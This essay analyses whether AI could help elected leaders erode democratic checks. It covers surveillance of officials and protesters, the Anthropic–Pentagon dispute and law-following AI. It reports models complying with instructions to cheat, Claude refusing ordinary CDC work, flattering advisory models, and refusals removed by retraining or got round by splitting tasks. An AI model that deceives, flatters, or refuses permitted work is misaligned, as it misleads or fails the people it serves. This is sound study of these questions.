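None of these effects happen until governments use AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that this will be slow even if AI improves quickly. People have to turn a capable model into a useful product, and organizations then have to change their procedures, train staff and sometimes wait for new laws. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the electrification of factories, whose owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned the factories, which took decades. They expect AI adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

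Bullock and colleagues expect much more from AI but describe similar delays. One government tried a system for detecting tax fraud, and inspectors confirmed that companies the model flagged did not exist. The tax department still followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings, a problem better software would not have fixed.

Agencies may also automate whatever is easiest. The IRS uses a fairly crude automated system to start audits of people who claim a tax credit for low earners, because their returns are simple enough for it to handle. This contributes to a high audit rate among those claimants, and Black single mothers bear a disproportionate share of the audits. Rich people's returns are too complicated for the system, so a leader would need much better AI to audit wealthy opponents than to harass poor ones.

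The U.S. government began keeping an inventory of its AI uses in 2023 and listed more than 1,000 across at least 38 departments and independent agencies. Most produced or simplified data, or helped officials make decisions. According to Bullock and colleagues, the inventory included no agents that complete varied and complex tasks on their own. The list shows that many agencies were willing to try AI, but it gives little information about how much of their work AI did, and it predates the wide availability of capable agents.

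Hammond attributes delay in the United States partly to procurement rules, judicial review, trouble hiring skilled people, and decades of accumulated procedures and outdated systems. Many of these exist to prevent waste and abuse, so a leader who did not care about either could skip them. DOGE, for instance, seems to have done little checking when it used ChatGPT to cancel humanities grants. Slow adoption is more likely at an agency that wants to pay pensions correctly than at one that wants to frighten people, because mistakes matter less to the second. It is also easier to equip one tax office or media regulator than a whole government.

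Critics might adopt AI sooner than governments because a small newsroom can start using a new tool without a public tender. Hammond expects AI to spread much faster in the private sector than in government. But organizing the work takes time. California's police records database, for instance, opened seven years after the law that made it possible.

### A capable state and a weak one

Suppose two elected governments want to punish newspapers with tax audits. One runs a capable state, where the tax office has complete digital records, its inspectors got their jobs in open competition, and courts enforce its bills. The other runs a weak state, where half the economy is off the books, inspectors owe their jobs to the governing party, and many people ignore tax demands. The three views differ on what AI would do in each state.

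| View | Capable state | Weak state |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up capture | Rapid once software can replace or overrule independent inspectors, because the records are ready to use | Slower at first because of poor records, but potentially a larger gain, since the government starts with so little |
| AI helps critics | Large gains for reporters while public records stay open | Gains mostly from leaks, videos and satellite images, because official records are thin |
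| Politics sets the pace | Little change, since majorities, judges and officials decide the outcome | Little change, since the outcome depends on how united the ruling party is |

In the weak state, the danger from AI depends largely on why the press is still free. If Way's explanation applies, newspapers survive because the government cannot organize a campaign against them, and even mediocre AI could be dangerous. But AI would not solve all of such a government's problems. In *Competitive Authoritarianism*, Levitsky and Way (2010) found that where ties to the West were weak, regimes lasted if both the state and the ruling party were well organized and cohesive. Regimes without that strength were unstable, though they rarely became democracies. AI might help officials keep records, but it is harder to see how it would keep party leaders from turning on one another.

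A country could also combine the worst of both, with the capable state's records and the weak state's patronage. Its government would already have good enough data and obedient enough inspectors, and would lack only the hours of work, which AI can already supply in quantity. In the fully capable state, the government's plan could still fail if the inspectors, or the software that replaced them, refused to process a plainly political list of audits.

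## Would AI systems carry out orders that officials refuse?

In 1971, Richard Nixon's White House had a list of political enemies. John Dean, the White House counsel, wrote a memo that August about how to "use the available federal machinery to screw our political enemies." The leaders of the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) declined to choose audit targets from the list. According to *The Unitary Executive (Part I)*, a post on the legal blog Point of Order, Nixon could have fired the treasury secretary or the tax commissioner at any time. But both believed they had their own duty to apply the law faithfully, and the IRS had a strong tradition of independence.

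AI could weaken the check that officials provide by refusing orders. A leader could use it to watch officials so closely that refusing becomes too dangerous, or to do their work without having to ask them.

### How officials resist, and when they comply

Officials can delay an order, refuse it, tell the press about it or resign. Delay is the hardest to detect, since a file can move slowly for ordinary reasons. Leaks can matter even after the harm is done. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) credits insiders with exposing the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and many other scandals.

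An official who resigns over an order draws attention to it but may not stop it. In October 1973, Nixon told Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. Their refusals showed the public that two senior law officers thought the order was wrong, but the next in line, Robert Bork, fired Cox that evening. The public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new special prosecutor, and Nixon left office ten months later.

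Officials also comply with orders that courts later find unlawful. On Friday 27 February 2026, Donald Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using products from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The agency that runs a shared AI service for the government suspended Anthropic's models that day. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP." By the end of the next week, the Treasury had removed the models. Six months later, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled the directive unlawful in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

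An order to drop a software supplier is much easier to accept than an order to audit the president's enemies, so this episode is weak evidence of how officials would respond to a plainly abusive one. But it shows that a president can change the behavior of many agencies within hours, without using AI, when the order is simple and officials see little reason to resist.

Refusing has also become riskier in the United States. Point of Order reports that the Trump administration has fired or forced out officials who would not help investigate or prosecute its political enemies. *Slaughter's Silence* (Bednar 2026) cites a recent survey in which only 22.5% of federal employees felt confident that they could report a suspected violation of the law without retaliation. In 2024, 72% said they could report one without fear of reprisal. The questions differed slightly, so the size of the fall is uncertain,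 but the wording probably doesn't explain most of it. Bednar, a law professor, blames the administration's broader attacks on the civil service, and it seems that ordinary dismissals can frighten officials without much use of software.

### AI that watches officials

Nagawa (2026) explains in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians cannot perfectly observe what they think or do. A minister who sees that a case is taking months may not know whether it is complicated or whether someone is stalling. Governments now collect more data on their own officials, and AI can merge and analyze records that were once kept in separate systems. A leader could then find and punish officials who seem disloyal on a large scale.

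Suppose a tax office wants to know who is obstructing politically motivated audits. Software could compare how long each inspector takes, which files they opened and whom they emailed afterwards. This might easily show that one inspector is three times slower than the rest, but the reason would be harder to establish, since the slow inspector may simply have the hardest cases. An honest manager would care whether the inspector was obstructing audits or handling harder cases, but a leader who wants to frighten the whole office might not.

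It may be easier to deter officials from leaking than from delaying. If only 12 people opened a document before it reached a newspaper, access records narrow the search to those 12. AI could check these records for every leak and every document, and could compare published quotations with employees' private messages.

What happened in the U.S. government in 2025 is less clear than some accounts suggest. In the best-supported case, which Rozenshtein describes, DOGE used a language model to sort employees' replies to its resignation offer. That is fairly ordinary administrative work, very different from searching for disloyalty. Elon Musk, who led DOGE, described a later email asking employees what they had accomplished as basically a check that they had a pulse and could reply.

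Reuters reported a more serious allegation in April 2025. Two people with knowledge of the matter said Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that DOGE was using AI to look for language hostile to Trump or Musk in employees' communications. The agency replied that it was not using AI to make personnel decisions with DOGE, but it did not directly address whether AI was monitoring its staff. The claim is plausible but unproven, and it doesn't show how well any such system worked.

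Employees who hear such reports may become more cautious even if the reports are false. Bednar cites preliminary research suggesting that some federal employees leave when they expect to lose their job protections, before the president has acted. In the recent survey, about 80% of respondents trusted their colleagues, but only 10% trusted their workplace's political leaders. Officials who trust one another can still coordinate quietly, but they may stop if they think software is monitoring their messages.

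Nagawa concludes that democracies need to update the laws protecting officials' autonomy, because those laws predate this kind of data collection. A law against firing people for reporting a crime protects them less if a manager can identify them early and give another reason for the dismissal.

### AI that does officials' work

An official under surveillance can still refuse an order and accept the punishment, but that choice disappears if software does the official's job. O'Keefe and colleagues list reasons why people sometimes resist a president: the law protects employees who refuse to break it, a later president might prosecute those who did break it, and many employees have moral or political commitments of their own. An AI system has none of these reasons by default. O'Keefe and colleagues expect suppliers to optimize government AI for obedience unless the law requires otherwise.

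They also expect such systems to be poor whistleblowers, because engineers will have to build them to protect government secrets. Officials who know this may give AI their most controversial work. AI agents might also act online without revealing that they work for the government, so the victim of a hack might never learn who was responsible. And if an AI system acts faster than a court can, people may have to seek compensation afterwards, which is especially difficult against the federal government.

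*It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) compares the civil service to ballast because its size and continuity slow policy changes. If AI did the work of civil servants, a single new instruction could redirect welfare payments toward one group or determine whom an immigration agency detains first.

The next president could reverse the instruction just as quickly, which may be some comfort if there is a fair election in between. But Schneier and Sanders think this would also make each transfer of power more consequential, because nothing would slow the winner down.

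Nobody may feel responsible for what such a system does. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call an arrangement in which responsibility is lost an "ethics sink." They argue that ethics sinks result from the way organizations are designed, and that AI doesn't inevitably create them. An agency could, for example, name an official who must answer for each kind of automated decision. That official would have a reason to object to an abusive instruction, so a leader trying to escape democratic checks may not want to appoint one.

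The replacement of officials by AI is still mostly a future threat. O'Keefe and colleagues write that even the best AI has yet to fundamentally transform the executive branch. They support some use of AI in government, and some of them favour extensive use. Even a heavily automated agency would need some people to write its instructions and maintain its systems, and those people could still refuse orders or leak information.

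### Refusals built into AI

Developers already train AI systems to refuse some requests, and a few have published rules on abuses of political power. Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed the cooperation of many people, and that Claude should refuse to help with them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic itself asks. The constitution covers the Claude models on general release, but not all of the specialized ones. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI ruled out using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes."

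Publishing a rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models responded to dishonest instructions. Participants earned more by reporting higher die rolls and could delegate the reporting to a person or a model. When told to cheat as much as possible, the models usually complied, while fewer than half of the human agents did. Safeguards reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on cheating placed in the user's request, which a government that wanted obedience would leave out.

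The experiment involved small sums of money and older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, so it is weak evidence of how a 2026 model would respond to an order to prosecute an opposition leader. But it is a reason to doubt that an AI system will object whenever a person would.

In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government so that the agency could do its work. The refusals seem to have been a nuisance rather than a defence of democracy, and fixing them was sensible. But Anthropic was able to change what the model would do for a customer, and a less scrupulous supplier might do the same for a worse purpose.

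A refusal also depends on the model recognizing the purpose of an order. A government could ask one AI system to list tax returns with unusual deductions and another to match the list against the names of newspaper owners. Each request might look routine. An experienced tax inspector would be more likely to notice the purpose, although governments can divide work among people in the same way.

If a model refuses an order, a government can try another supplier or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. DOGE reportedly used such a model on employees' emails. A capable technical team can retrain an open-weight model to remove many of its refusals, and the developer cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

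A president could also order a custom model. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) describes one that would gather information from across the government and advise the president directly. He notes that several restrictions on AI in the U.S. government come from executive orders or agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. Constitutional rights would still limit how the model could monitor Americans, and Congress could attach conditions to its funding. He also warns that a model inclined to flatter its user could create an echo chamber in the Oval Office. Such a model might not tell a president that a plan was illegal, whereas a cautious official might.

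### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's insistence on limits to the U.S. government's use of its Claude models led to a dispute in 2026. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic supplied national security users with dedicated models called Claude Gov, under terms less restrictive than its commercial policy. In July 2025, the company won a two-year agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

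That autumn, the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to remove most of the remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised these concerns.

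The limits existed only in the contract. The District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. Anthropic also could not see the department's prompts, or change or shut down a model after delivering it. If the department had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company might not have known.

Anthropic held out, and Trump issued his order to the agencies. Hegseth then announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk," a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. He also barred every military contractor from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal to provide AI to the Pentagon.

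Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, under different laws. In California, the district court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing it and denied it a fair process. It also found that Hegseth's designation exceeded his authority. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The court said the department could choose any supplier it liked, but could not use national security as an excuse to punish a critic.

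But in the other case, which concerned a separate designation under a different law, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the same court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

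The dispute weakens the idea that suppliers' limits can replace officials' refusals. The government found another supplier almost at once and imposed penalties that might discourage other companies from refusing. Anthropic makes this argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. But no judge has found that the department wanted Claude for an illegal purpose, so the case is only an indirect test of what would happen if a leader tried to use AI to escape democratic checks.

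The government also found it hard to give up Anthropic. The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, his under secretary emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a contract. In April, officials began discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency was reportedly deploying it. A supplier with unusually good AI can therefore bargain with a government, but only until a rival offers something as good.

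The appeals court's reasoning could make a model trained to refuse abusive orders look like a security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform functions the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract. At a hearing in May, he and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

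### The case for letting elected leaders decide

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military. His punishment of the company may have been unlawful, but his complaint has some merit. Voters choose a president and can remove one who governs badly, but they don't choose an AI company's employees or most career officials. An official who quietly delays a lawful policy thwarts the people who voted for it. Tactics that obstruct an abusive leader can also obstruct a reformer trying to clean up a corrupt agency.

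The U.S. Supreme Court adopted a strong version of this view in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to fire commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Six of the nine justices held that this protection was unconstitutional and overruled a precedent that had stood since 1935.

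Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person so that the public knows whom to blame. Officials who use that power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. If the president can't fire those officials, Roberts argued, voters can't hold them accountable. Three justices dissented, arguing that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that the historical evidence is much less clear than the majority claimed.

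The president can now probably fire the members of dozens of similar commissions without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court protected the Federal Reserve, the U.S. central bank, in a separate decision that day. The Court did not settle whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officers and ordinary civil servants from dismissal. Bednar thinks the best reading of *Slaughter* leaves their protections in place, because the case concerned only the heads of an agency. But Roberts wrote broadly about the president's "subordinates," and Bednar expects the administration to cite this language to defend further dismissals. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the wording was exceptionally broad.

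*Slaughter* makes it easier for a president to remove the people best placed to refuse an order on behalf of a whole agency, and to install someone who will replace caseworkers with AI. The decision gives the president more legal authority over officials, and AI could add the practical control that Rozenshtein expects. But officials have never relied only on legal protection to resist. Treasury and IRS leaders had no such protection when they refused Nixon.

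Saikrishna Prakash, a law professor who supports presidential control, doubts that the decision gives presidents much more power. He argues that presidents already gain practical control of most commissions once they appoint a majority of members. Point of Order replies that if appointing members were enough, the president would not also need the power to fire them without cause. It adds that, on the broadest reading of *Slaughter*, an official who considers an order illegal may disagree or resign but has no standing to block it.

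Bednar makes a more practical objection. He says the evidence suggests that presidents' success in achieving their goals depends mainly on competent agencies and less on tighter control. Officials who fear dismissal give less candid advice, so political appointees make worse decisions. Courts may also be unable to repair the damage. In one case, a judge found that the administration had unlawfully fired thousands of recently hired employees, but he did not order it to reinstate them because many had found new jobs and some of their old posts no longer existed.

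Supporters of law-following AI, including O'Keefe and Winter, want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break the law even when the person in charge tells them to. These agents would carry out lawful policies without the delays that frustrate elected leaders, but they would refuse to audit people for being on an enemies list. O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether government AI could automatically comply with court orders or report abuses to Congress. Congress might require these features in any AI the government buys, though a legislature loyal to the president would have little reason to.

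Someone would still have to decide what the law requires. The president's lawyers could write an opinion approving a doubtful order, and an AI system might have no better authority to consult until a court ruled. The two Anthropic cases show how hard it can be to decide what the law requires, since federal courts reached opposite results on closely related designations. Law-following AI would also do little to stop legal erosion of democratic checks. If a parliament lowered the retirement age for judges, the system would process the resulting dismissals, at least until a court struck the law down.

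## Does AI surveillance suppress opposition or misfire?

A leader with obedient officials would still face protesters, reporters and rival parties. People who expect a rapid capture assume that AI surveillance could find and stop these opponents before they became dangerous. Governments already use it against protesters, and in China it seems to reduce unrest. But software makes many mistakes when it searches for unknown opponents, and the innocent people it flags may turn against the government.

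### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI surveillance works comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*. They compared unrest and police purchases across Chinese prefectures, the level of government below the province. They used news reports to count 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found about 28,000 in which public security agencies bought from facial recognition companies.

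Local police bought more of this AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the figures typically vary), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and more of the new hires worked at desks. This fits the prediction that AI would let leaders rely on fewer people, although people still had to analyze the output.

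Finding out whether the AI reduced unrest was harder. Places with more unrest bought more AI, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, because some conditions make unrest more likely, especially on days when people are already protesting elsewhere in China. They used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations of thunder, rain, visibility and other measures that best predicted unrest. They then checked whether those conditions led to less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more AI.

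In China, one standard deviation more AI cut the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter. AI and cameras together cut it by about half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. These figures describe only the extra unrest that comes with favourable weather, so they don't mean that AI prevented a quarter of all Chinese protests.

AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools had no similar effect, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects better government in prefectures that buy AI. But police chose where to buy, and those places might have differed in other ways, such as having more informers. The basic estimate for AI alone is statistically significant only at the 10% level, though some versions meet the usual, stricter 5% level. And a contract shows that police bought a system, but not whether they used it to arrest organizers or whether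 fear of it kept people at home.

Beraja and colleagues found evidence that facial recognition made China's already powerful police force somewhat better at preventing local unrest. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

### Cameras at protests in other countries

Moscow's metro introduced a facial recognition system called Sfera as a convenient way to pay fares. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that by 2022, police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also reported that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, when no protest had yet taken place.

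Police in democracies have started using facial recognition at protests too. Biometric Update's *ICE FBI expand facial recognition use to protest investigations* reports that US immigration agents and the FBI have extended it to protest investigations. In Minneapolis, the footage could include protesters, legal observers, journalists and passersby. Once the software produces a name, agents can investigate that person and keep the record for years, even if they never make an arrest.

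British police first used live facial recognition at a protest on 16 May 2026, during an anti-immigration march in London, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026). The cameras compare everyone who passes with a list of wanted people. In the first four months of 2026, 1.7 million scans in London led to 44 arrests, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026). Neither report measures whether the cameras led fewer people to protest, so we can't compare them with the Chinese study.

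Sania and colleagues followed six AI systems from conception to current use. Besides Sfera, they studied number-plate cameras in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain, a welfare-fraud detector in Amsterdam, an Israeli system for choosing military targets in Gaza, and a policing platform in Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has detained Uyghurs on a large scale. They found many of the same dangerous features in democracies and autocracies, including merged databases and unenforced rules.

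The systems in Xinjiang and Moscow are highly centralized, so leaders can direct them with few legal obstacles. The American number-plate network is fragmented, and no single official controls it. A private company, Flock Safety, supplies cameras in more than 6,000 cities to police, businesses and homeowners' associations. But informal sharing still lets federal agencies get around state laws that restrict the data. Police have to record a reason for each search, but they often write something too vague for an auditor to check. A president might therefore get much of the benefit of a national tracking system without asking Congress for one.

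Fragmentation also makes a system hard to shut down, because thousands of customers would have to decide separately to stop using it. Of the six systems, only Amsterdam's was formally dismantled, after audits found bias. But Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable abuse, leaving features that prevent it to later research. Their comparison is good evidence of how abuse can happen, but not of how often it happens or how well these systems suppress opposition.

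### Why unknown opponents are hard to find

Software that looks for threats gives each person a score, and the government has to decide how high a score should trigger action. If the threshold is low, the software flags many harmless people as threats, and too many of these false positives cause public anger. Raising the threshold reduces that risk but produces more false negatives, real opponents the government misses, and too many of those leave the opposition free to organize. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this trade-off the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

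When opponents are rare, a larger share of the people AI surveillance flags are false positives. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, of whom 1,000 are organizing against the government. A detector catches 99% of the organizers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It finds 990 organizers, but it also flags 99,990 other people, so only about one flagged person in 100 is an organizer.

In general, if a share π of the population are organizers, the detector catches a share t of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of everyone else, the proportion of flagged people who really are organizers is

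πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

Here π is 0.0001, so even a small f produces far more false alarms than true ones. The table keeps t at 99%.

| False-positive rate (f) | Organizers found | False alarms | Flagged people who are organizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 99,990 | About 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 990 | 9,999 | About 1 in 11 |
| 0.01% | 990 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 2 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is true for a given error rate, but better AI might lower it, and a detector as accurate as the one in the last row would be very useful to a secret police force. A government could also run the people it flagged through a second detector. If that detector were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would cut the 99,990 false alarms to about 1,000 and still find 980 organizers.

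Errors in different kinds of data usually occur together, though. A priest or a union representative may have phone records that look like an organizer's, and their messages and travel may look suspicious for the same reasons, so a person would have to investigate. At half an hour each, checking everyone flagged in the first row would occupy about 28 officers for a year, which almost any government could afford. At two weeks each, it would occupy about 4,500. The number of officers needed to check false alarms therefore depends heavily on how much work it takes to rule someone out, and AI could reduce that work too.

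Some existing systems have very low false-positive rates, but they do an easier job. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) reports that police in Western Australia scanned 1.38 million faces over five months and had nine incorrect alerts, or 0.00065% of scans. At that rate, scanning everyone in a country of 10 million once would produce about 65 false alarms. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated the rate. The share of alerts that were wrong is much higher. Police reported 122 arrests, 146 encounters with registered sex offenders and 10 people located for welfare checks. If each came from a separate alert, about 3% of alerts were wrong.

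The Australian cameras matched faces to photographs of people already on a list, but a photograph can't show whether a stranger will organize a strike next month. Even face matching can go badly wrong for an individual. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) describes how police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, over a burglary more than 100 miles away.

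Opponents can also change their behavior. If police look for certain words or clusters of phones, organizers can use other words and leave their phones at home. Officials may also manipulate the figures, hiding unrest or exaggerating threats depending on whether their superiors want calm or vigilance. More accurate software alone would not solve either problem.

### China's health codes

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's Health Code system during the COVID-19 pandemic. It gave people a green, yellow or red code that could determine whether they could travel or even leave home. Some people received red codes and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. Resentment at this and other restrictions grew, and in November 2022 protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December, the government announced that it would greatly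 relax its COVID rules. It also punished some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings from strict control to sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

The protests show that heavy surveillance does not always prevent mass opposition. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* makes the same point, noting that the anti-lockdown movement grew for months despite extensive surveillance and censorship. But the codes are a poor test of whether AI can find dissidents, because they were officially meant to find people who might have a disease. Long lockdowns and economic strain would probably have angered people even if every code had been correct.

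The best-known abuse of the health codes was deliberate, not a false positive. In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned codes red to stop customers of several rural banks from travelling to protest after a corruption scandal. The officials did not need to predict who might protest, because these customers were already trying to get their money back. The incident damaged trust in the codes and shows how easily a government can use a digital system against a group it has already identified.

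### How repression damages the data

AI learns to detect dissent from examples of it. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression makes those examples scarce, because people hide their opinions or express them in coded language. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports that AI censorship becomes less accurate as repression increases, especially during political crises, when a government needs it most.

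*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes the experiment. Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, using a model that a Chinese company had developed to detect politically sensitive content. Training on more of the same censored data improved accuracy very little, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, who could write more freely, improved it significantly. China's censors may therefore benefit from free speech in other countries.

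Foreign data has limits too. Nathan Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, writes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) that people inside China use slang and wordplay that rarely appear on Western platforms. Chinese platforms still use human reviewers for ambiguous posts. But once the authorities know what to look for, the software can be very effective. In September 2025, a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing immortality. Comments about it spread on Chinese social media before the authorities suppressed them. One man then found that a private joke he had sent to a colleague on the messaging app WeChat never arrived.

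Yang studied the censorship of posts, so the findings don't directly show that AI would also struggle to identify organizers from their movements or bank records. People can avoid writing a slogan more easily than they can avoid using money. Newer language models may also have less trouble with hidden meanings, since they learn from huge amounts of text written in free countries.

Yang's argument is less reassuring for a democracy where people have spoken freely for decades, because a newly elected leader inherits excellent data on who believes what. People might become more careful as the government became more repressive, but their old posts would still exist. The data problem would therefore protect the opposition least at the start of erosion, when many checks are still working and the leader most wants to weaken them.

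### Opponents the government already knows

A leader can identify the people who run most democratic checks without AI surveillance, because judges sign their rulings, reporters put their names on articles, and opposition leaders appear on ballots. El Salvador's new legislature, for example, already knew which judges it wanted to dismiss.

A government could use AI surveillance differently against these people, by searching years of records for an unpaid tax bill, an affair or a meeting that would look bad in a headline. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can help a government identify known individuals and sort leads for investigators. The false-positive problem mostly disappears, because the government has already decided whom it wants to harm.

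The problem of false alarms is also much smaller when there are few suspects. If one of 12 officials leaked a document, a detector as accurate as the one in the table's first row would probably catch the leaker and would produce, on average, about 0.1 false alarms.

But known opponents rely on many people whom the government doesn't know. A party needs volunteers, and a newspaper needs readers who will talk to its reporters. If police arrest a protest organizer, someone unknown to them may take over. The calibration dilemma protects this wider opposition much better than it protects a supreme court, so a political leader may be able to capture the court long before they can prevent protests about it.

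### When false positives are useful

A government that wants people to be afraid may not mind making mistakes. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "dictator's dividend," the obedience a ruler gains when people overestimate what AI can see. Someone who believes a camera can recognize every protester may stay home even if the camera is broken. News that police have arrested an innocent person could make others even more cautious.

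The authorities in Xinjiang seem to have cared little about avoiding mistakes. Sania and colleagues report that the policing platform combined advanced cameras with simple, arbitrary rules, and treated signs such as changes in facial expression as suspicious. The platform still contributed to mass detention. A detector too inaccurate to find 1,000 real organizers can still help a government that is willing to detain a whole community.

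Fear is less effective at making people obey if obeying doesn't keep them safe. Frightened people may also hide their anger so well that the government does not see a revolt coming. Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but many women kept defying it. In January 2026, millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. The government survived by using extreme violence, which may have killed more than 30,000 people. Despite its cameras, it still needed people willing to shoot, and an elected leader in the early stages of erosion may not have enough of them.

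Wrongly flagging people can also lose an elected government votes. The 99,990 people wrongly flagged in the example are 1% of all adults. If police questioned each of them, and each changed their vote along with four relatives or friends, the government could lose the support of up to 5% of the electorate, which is enough to decide many elections. Voters can easily recognize a wrongful arrest, which makes it riskier for a leader than a subtler abuse.

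A government can lose fewer votes this way by acting less visibly. People whom the software wrongly adds to a watchlist or selects for a tax audit may never learn why, so they have no particular reason to vote against the government. A government could also direct the mistakes at people with little electoral power. In tests, Amsterdam's welfare-fraud detector wrongly flagged applications from non-Dutch citizens more often. These applicants can't vote in national elections, yet the city dropped the system after audits. Auditors and city officials protected them, but that may not happen where a leader already controls the auditors.

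### From China to a competitive democracy

An elected leader might buy the same surveillance software as Chinese police but could not use it in the same way. Chinese police don't have to persuade an independent judge that someone they have identified committed an offence. In a democracy, attending a peaceful protest is usually legal, so identifying a protester gives the police less to act on. They could still look for an unrelated offence, and being identified can be very dangerous for someone the government could deport.

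The Chinese study also counts protests, demands and threats, many of which probably had little to do with changing the government. As PRIO notes, people in China often protest about unpaid wages, land seizures or local corruption. China has no opposition party that could turn these complaints into votes. So we can't learn from the study whether surveillance would weaken a party campaigning for office, whether voters would punish the leader who ordered it, or what happens when a newspaper exposes the system or a court bans it.

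Courts can restrain surveillance only if governments obey them. In 2019, Moscow's metro cameras identified Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone. He took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights and won in 2023, but Russia had stopped recognizing the court in 2022. The ruling gives more protection to protesters in countries that still accept the court's authority.

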